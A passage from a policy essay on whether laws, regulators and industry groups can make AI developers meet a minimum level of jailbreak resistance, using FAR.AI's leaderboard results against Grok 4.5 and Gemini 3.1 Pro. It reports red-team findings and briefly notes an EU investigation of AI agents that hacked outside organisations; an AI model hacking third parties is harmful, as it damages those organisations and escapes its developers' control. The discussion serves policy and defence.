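Meserole told Congress that companies need clear guidance on what they may share under antitrust and export control law. Under export control law, details about chemical or biological weapons may count as controlled information when they cross a border, which is one more obstacle to helping Chinese developers. Companies also want to know whether the public could obtain what they tell a government agency. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties or creates new reporting duties. These requests are reasonable, but the Forum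 has exchanged jailbreaks under existing law, so antitrust doesn't explain why a developer leaves a known weakness unfixed.

### Testing one another's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results, including some on jailbreaks. Such tests give good assurance because each company knows what to look for and has little reason to flatter the other. But these two were already among the more careful developers. A test of Grok by Anthropic would do more to raise the minimum level of protection, though SpaceXAI might reasonably suspect its competitor's motives, a problem that a neutral tester avoids.

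AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that in May SpaceXAI was among five companies that had agreed to give CAISI access to models for government testing before release. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that in September the company went further and signed a joint commitment on independent audits and internal controls with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. All four companies on the leaderboard are therefore taking part, which makes this agreement more promising for the least-protected developer than anything the Forum has done, but it is only "morally binding", so nobody can enforce it.

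SpaceXAI is also a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched two days before the leaderboard came out. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), the alliance campaigns for open models on the grounds that they help defenders. That is a different goal from setting a common minimum for safeguards, but SpaceXAI's membership shows that the company will join industry groups when their aims suit it.

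Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their own standards body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers police themselves. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law, and a government agency oversees it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, however, reports that the AI companies want to launch theirs by early 2027 without government oversight. Such a body could give its members the assurance needed in the first two-developer case, and it might improve Google's safeguards. It could do little about a company that stayed out, unless customers or governments began to require its approval.

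## What laws and governments require of the least-protected developer

An industry body can do little about a company that isn't a member, but a law can still bind that company. Whether the law makes the company's models harder to misuse depends on whether the law covers the company, whether it requires a level of protection or only a published policy, who does the testing, and whether it reaches foreign and open-weight models. The table gives the answers for Google and SpaceXAI, whose models FAR.AI broke in July.

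| | Binds Google and SpaceXAI? | What they must do | Who tests | Foreign and open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Reduce the risk of large-scale harm | The developer, with outside evaluators under the Code of Practice; the AI Office can also test | Covers both, if offered in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Publish a safety policy and follow it | The developer | Covers both, if the developer is large enough |
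| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Much the same as in California | The developer | Much the same as in California |
| US federal policy | No general rule | Cooperate voluntarily | Government bodies, mostly by agreement | No general rule |

### What the EU AI Act demands

The EU's AI Act reaches furthest. It covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether the company is based "within the Union or in a third country" (Article 2, in the law firm Osborne Clarke's 2026 copy of the Act). The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

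The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires providers of these models to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", and to assess and mitigate the risks they find. Providers must therefore make models safer as well as write a policy, but the Act doesn't specify how well safeguards must work. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, point out that it also doesn't specify which tests count as meaningful evidence.

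The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, comes closer to setting a level of protection. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaking as an example. The drafters add that companies will often have to adopt at least the state of the art.

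That wording helps FAR.AI's argument. If Anthropic and OpenAI already block a class of attack in their commercial products, a rival whose model is open to the same attack would struggle to show that its safeguards are state of the art. But "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold, so the AI Office would have to argue each case.

Google signed the whole Code. SpaceXAI, listed under its old name in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signed only the safety chapter, the one relevant here. Meta and the main Chinese developers are not on the list. They must still comply with the Act, but have to demonstrate their compliance in some other way.

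Whether a company signed the Code is a poor guide to how well it protects its models. Emmerson and colleagues scored developers out of 100 on four kinds of risk named in the Code. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Mistral, which signed the whole Code, scored 9.4, while China's Z.ai, which didn't sign, scored 62.8. The researchers reworded harmful requests and placed them in realistic scenarios instead of using FAR.AI's jailbreaks, so their scores measure a somewhat different kind of protection.

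Developers do most of the testing. The European Commission's *Recital 114* allows this testing to be internal or external "as appropriate". The Code goes further and calls for signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. FAR.AI lacked access to that version for most of the models it ranked. Signatories also may not retaliate against these evaluators, and normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. A developer need not give this access if it shows its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process.

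### Open-weight models under EU law

Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt the developer from the duties on systemic risk. A chart in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows an exemption from the paperwork duties for free, open-source models, but none from adversarial testing or risk reduction.

A strict reading of the Code could stop an open release. Its examples of adversarial pressure include attacks that retrain the model, and safeguards must suit the way the developer distributes it. A company that can't make the remaining risk acceptable shouldn't release the model, and the Code suggests holding back the weights at first as one measure. Since nobody can yet make refusals that reliably survive retraining, a very capable open-weight model would have to be safe for some other reason, such as lacking the dangerous knowledge.

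The law can do much less after a model is released. The Commission can order a recall, but people who have downloaded the model keep their copies. Someone who removes the safeguards with a little extra training usually takes on no duties, because Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally treat a person who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change took more than a third as much computation as training the original.

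One clause in the Code depends on what rivals have released. It exempts developers from protecting a model against theft if a more capable open-weight model is already available. Samwald and colleagues include no such exemption for safeguards against misuse, so a signatory can't drop those safeguards just because a rival has none.

### What Brussels has done with its powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and take a model off the EU market. In May, it still relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not yet agreed to provide access to its Mythos model.

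The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 3% would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. A fine close to that size would cost far more than the safeguards.

So far the Office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of the most advanced models. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. Most of these companies weren't already talking to the Office informally, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

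The Commission prefers to start with private talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. That is a sensible way to get a cooperative company to improve, but outsiders can't tell whether the Office has raised FAR.AI's findings with Google or SpaceXAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that did best on FAR.AI's leaderboard, have received the toughest public attention. When asked about OpenAI's agents in September, a European Commission spokesperson said that the Commission can recall models and that providers needed to "get their house in order". By October the EU was investigating both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The investigations concern what the companies' own agents did, which is a separate danger from misuse, so a company whose models reliably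 refuse to help terrorists can still be bad at containing its own experiments.

Staffing limits how many problems the Office can pursue at once. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the Office had 145 staff in July, 38 of them in the AI safety team. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That would include Google and probably SpaceXAI, but only if the Office looks beyond the two leading companies.

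### California and New York enforce the developer's own promises

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies most fully to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose corporate group earned over $500 million in the previous year. Google and SpaceXAI almost certainly qualify. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how the company decides which safeguards to apply.

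California's requirement that a company "comply with" its own framework turns a voluntary policy into a legal duty, but the company still chooses what to promise. If SpaceXAI keeps the fixed limit from its 2025 policy in its framework, California can hold it to that limit. If a company's framework doesn't mention jailbreaks, or lets the company relax its safeguards when rivals are careless, California can enforce only those weaker terms.

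SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can already get in similar form, but only if they can get it "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't use the common excuse that its model's help with a weapon doesn't count because a rival's chatbot gives the same help. This rules out part of the reasoning behind marginal-risk clauses, but the law still doesn't say how strong the safeguards must be.

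SpaceXAI, the least-protected developer in FAR.AI's test, may not have met even the disclosure rules. California requires a transparency report by the time a company deploys a new frontier model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken the law by releasing Grok 4.5 without one. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than the cost of employing a small team of engineers for a year.

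New York came close to requiring more. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A regulator could have argued that a model anyone can jailbreak for a few hundred dollars fails that test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended version drops the ban and largely follows California's law. It adds a state office to oversee developers, a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Its requirements take effect on 1 January 2027.

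Neither California nor New York requires developers to use outside testers. California only requires them to describe the extent to which they used any. Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law requiring annual independent audits. The California and New York laws don't exempt open-weight models, but their revenue thresholds could exclude a small company with a very capable model. California would also find it hard to collect a penalty from a Chinese developer with no assets in the state.

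### Washington's attempt to override the states

No federal law sets minimum safeguards. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government vetting of the most powerful new models. The Center for AI Safety reported that by August the White House had decided not to publish its AI framework, so outsiders can't compare what the White House asks of each developer.

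The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called on Congress to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

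If Congress overrode these laws without replacing them, Google and SpaceXAI would lose their main American duties to publish safety policies and follow them. The immediate effect on jailbreaks would probably be small, because the state laws don't require any particular level of protection against them. But Americans would lose the chance to build a stronger rule on these laws, as Illinois has begun to do with audits.

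### The restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The strongest American intervention came through export controls. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

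Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to search for software vulnerabilities. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after working with Anthropic on a better way to detect and block jailbreaks.

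OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a milder restriction. At the government's request, OpenAI previewed the model to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June before releasing it publicly on 9 July. During testing before release, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks "within hours", and OpenAI said it had fixed them. This testing seems to have improved the model, although the institute might have found the same flaws without the government's delay.

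The table sets these restrictions beside FAR.AI's July results.

| Model | Public release in 2026 | Federal restriction | Universal jailbreaks found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Suspended for 18 days | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | Limited preview for 13 days | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Same week as GPT-5.6 | None reported | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | None reported | 18 |

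The government restricted the two models that FAR.AI could not break, and the public record shows no restrictions on the two it broke. Officials didn't have the leaderboard when they acted, and the US testing centre CAISI may have examined Grok 4.5 in private, since SpaceXAI had agreed to such testing in May. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out before the June executive order. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 around the time it returned from suspension, so its good result may partly reflect the improvements Anthropic made while it was suspended.

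Even so, the contrast is hard to defend as a policy on misuse. One narrow jailbreak was enough to remove Fable 5, while Grok 4.5 went on sale with far weaker safeguards. The order's legal basis was nationality, as the law firm Steptoe notes, and had little to do with protection. If Anthropic had been able to identify its American users, an American who wanted to misuse Fable 5 would have kept access.

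### What a rule based on capability alone misses

Dangerous new abilities appear first in the most capable models, which is a good reason to start with those models. But the risk of misuse depends only partly on capability.

Suppose one model could give a misuser 10 units of help and its safeguards fail 2% of the time, while a slightly older model could give 8 units and its safeguards fail 60% of the time. The expected help is 0.2 units from the newer model and 4.8 from the older one, which makes the older one 24 times as dangerous. A rule based only on capability would wrongly single out the newer model.

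Grok 4.5 was close to this case. The Center for AI Safety judged it less capable overall than the leading models but comparable to versions of Claude and GPT from earlier in the year, and it ranked second on one coding benchmark. GPT-5.5 is another example. In April, Transformer reported that it was about as capable of cyberattacks as Mythos, which Anthropic was withholding, yet OpenAI put a version of GPT-5.5 on general sale.

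The EU's rules have a similar gap, because the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's drafters said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would face these duties. They urged the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. This would keep the workload manageable, but a model could drop out of the rules because a competitor had released a better one, even though it would be just as useful to a bomb-maker as before. Adam Gleave's proposed absolute threshold avoids this problem.

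A better rule would cover models based on their capability and use safeguard tests to decide what developers must fix. Claude, Grok and Gemini would then undergo the same jailbreak tests, regardless of how they ranked on general benchmarks.

### The three uses FAR.AI proposes

FAR.AI suggests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that governments could make its Minimal Standard a condition of public purchasing, use it to decide how to spend limited testing budgets, and use it as a reference point for international agreement. No government has publicly adopted it for any of these purposes.

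**Public purchasing** rules are the easiest to put into practice, because a government can set conditions on what it buys without a new law. The US government already does this for other aims. A July 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its tests of truthfulness and political neutrality. The government hasn't set a comparable condition for resistance to jailbreaks, and in September 2025 its purchasing agency arranged for federal agencies to use Grok for 42 cents per agency.

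A state such as California or New York could refuse to buy from a developer whose models fail the standard, even if Congress overrode other state AI laws. Trump's December 2025 order told officials to exempt states' own purchases of AI from their proposal for a federal override.

A purchasing rule would have to cover the developer's public models as well as the version it sells to the state. Civil servants are unlikely to jailbreak a chatbot to build a weapon, and safeguards on the government version would not stop others from misusing the public one. The rule would have little effect on open-weight developers that don't sell to governments.

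A small regulator could use FAR.AI's results to save a lot of testing work. Once a search costing a few thousand dollars has found dozens of universal jailbreaks in a model, the regulator has enough evidence to demand improvements. It can reserve its most skilled testers for models that pass the search, where only adaptive attacks are likely to find weaknesses. It can divide testing by subject in the same way, since a model that resists jailbreaks in biology may still be vulnerable in chemistry. The AI Office has come closest to using the results this way by hiring FAR.AI's consortium for threat models and benchmarks, but it hasn't adopted the standard.

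Countries can agree on a list of attacks for testing models more easily than on a general promise to make AI safe, because their officials can run the same tests and compare the results. The officials would have to share some of the attacks with each other while keeping them secret from developers, which takes a good deal of trust.

### Rules that stop at borders

Someone in one country can misuse a model from another, so national rules leave gaps unless they cover imports or other governments adopt similar rules. The EU's rules cover imports. Export controls instead limit what leaves a country.

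On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. But the draft doesn't restrict foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, as most misusers abroad would. It also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, so it wouldn't affect the copies of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models now in circulation.

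Under the draft, future open releases would go through a simplified licensing process. This could matter more than the rest of the draft, because a dangerous open-weight model can't be stopped once its developer publishes it. Chinese officials could use the process to check whether a model helps with weapons and how easily users can remove its safeguards. The published summary doesn't suggest that they plan to, and officials deciding on export licences may care more about keeping a technical lead than about protecting people abroad.

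Government testers cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes bodies from the EU, the UK, the US, Japan and several other countries. They have run joint tests of models in different languages and of AI agents. The network could adopt a common set of jailbreaks, and its members could divide the work, as the UK and the US did when they assessed Kimi K3 together in July. But it can't order a developer to fix anything, and China isn't a member. China has instead led 29 countries in founding a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Any agreement that covers the main open-weight developers will need support from both groups.

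### The case against compulsory minimums

AI changes faster than legislators write rules, so a statute that listed particular jailbreaks would be out of date before it took effect. The EU's drafters warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which covered only a handful of models when the Act passed, could cover hundreds within a few years. They recommended reviewing the Code about every two years, but developers replace their models much more often.

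Legislators can put the duty in the law and leave the list of attacks to a body that can update it every few months. The Code's reference to the state of the art has a similar effect, since the requirement rises as defences improve, but companies can't be sure in advance what will satisfy it. A regularly updated test would give them a clearer target. The body in charge would need to be independent of the companies it judges.

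Cost is a weaker reason to exempt small developers than it seems. Anthropic's published results suggest that good safeguards add little to the cost of running a model, and the Code lets smaller companies report in less detail. The fixed cost of building and testing safeguards is harder for a startup to bear, which is why the American laws have revenue limits. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when a small company releases it, and an exemption would allow the kind of poorly protected model that FAR.AI worries about. Giving small developers free testing and shared training data would be better than exempting their most dangerous models.

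Legitimate users have more reason to complain about the suspension of Fable 5. Dozens of cybersecurity leaders questioned the government's case against the model, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026), and Anthropic says defenders use the ability in question every day. The suspension was meant to reduce misuse, but it also drove customers away from one of the best-protected models available. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that automated work stopped partway and that companies rushed to replace Fable 5, in some cases with cheaper Chinese models.

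This counts strongly against sudden bans and somewhat less against minimum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI both objected to case-by-case decisions, and Anthropic asked for a process set in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". With a published minimum, companies would know before release what their models must withstand, and a regulator could give them time to fix a narrow flaw. A compulsory standard would still need a limit on wrongly refused requests, which FAR.AI's first version lacks.

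The last objection is that American rules would help China. If US developers must delay releases and refuse more requests while Chinese companies publish their weights, the US could lose customers and part of its technical lead without making anyone safer. Open-weight models reduce what a minimum standard for closed models can achieve, and a developer can fairly ask why it should be fined for giving help that anyone can download.

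However, a minimum standard for safeguards slows developers mainly by delaying releases. It doesn't limit how capable a model can be or how fast a company can train the next one. GPT-5.6's limited preview lasted 13 days, about a tenth of a four-month lead over open-weight models, and a developer that tests its safeguards during training could lose less time. The rules also don't have to favour Chinese companies. The EU applies the same duties to DeepSeek as to Google if both offer advanced models there, though it hasn't yet shown that it can enforce them against a developer whose model is already on thousands of private computers.
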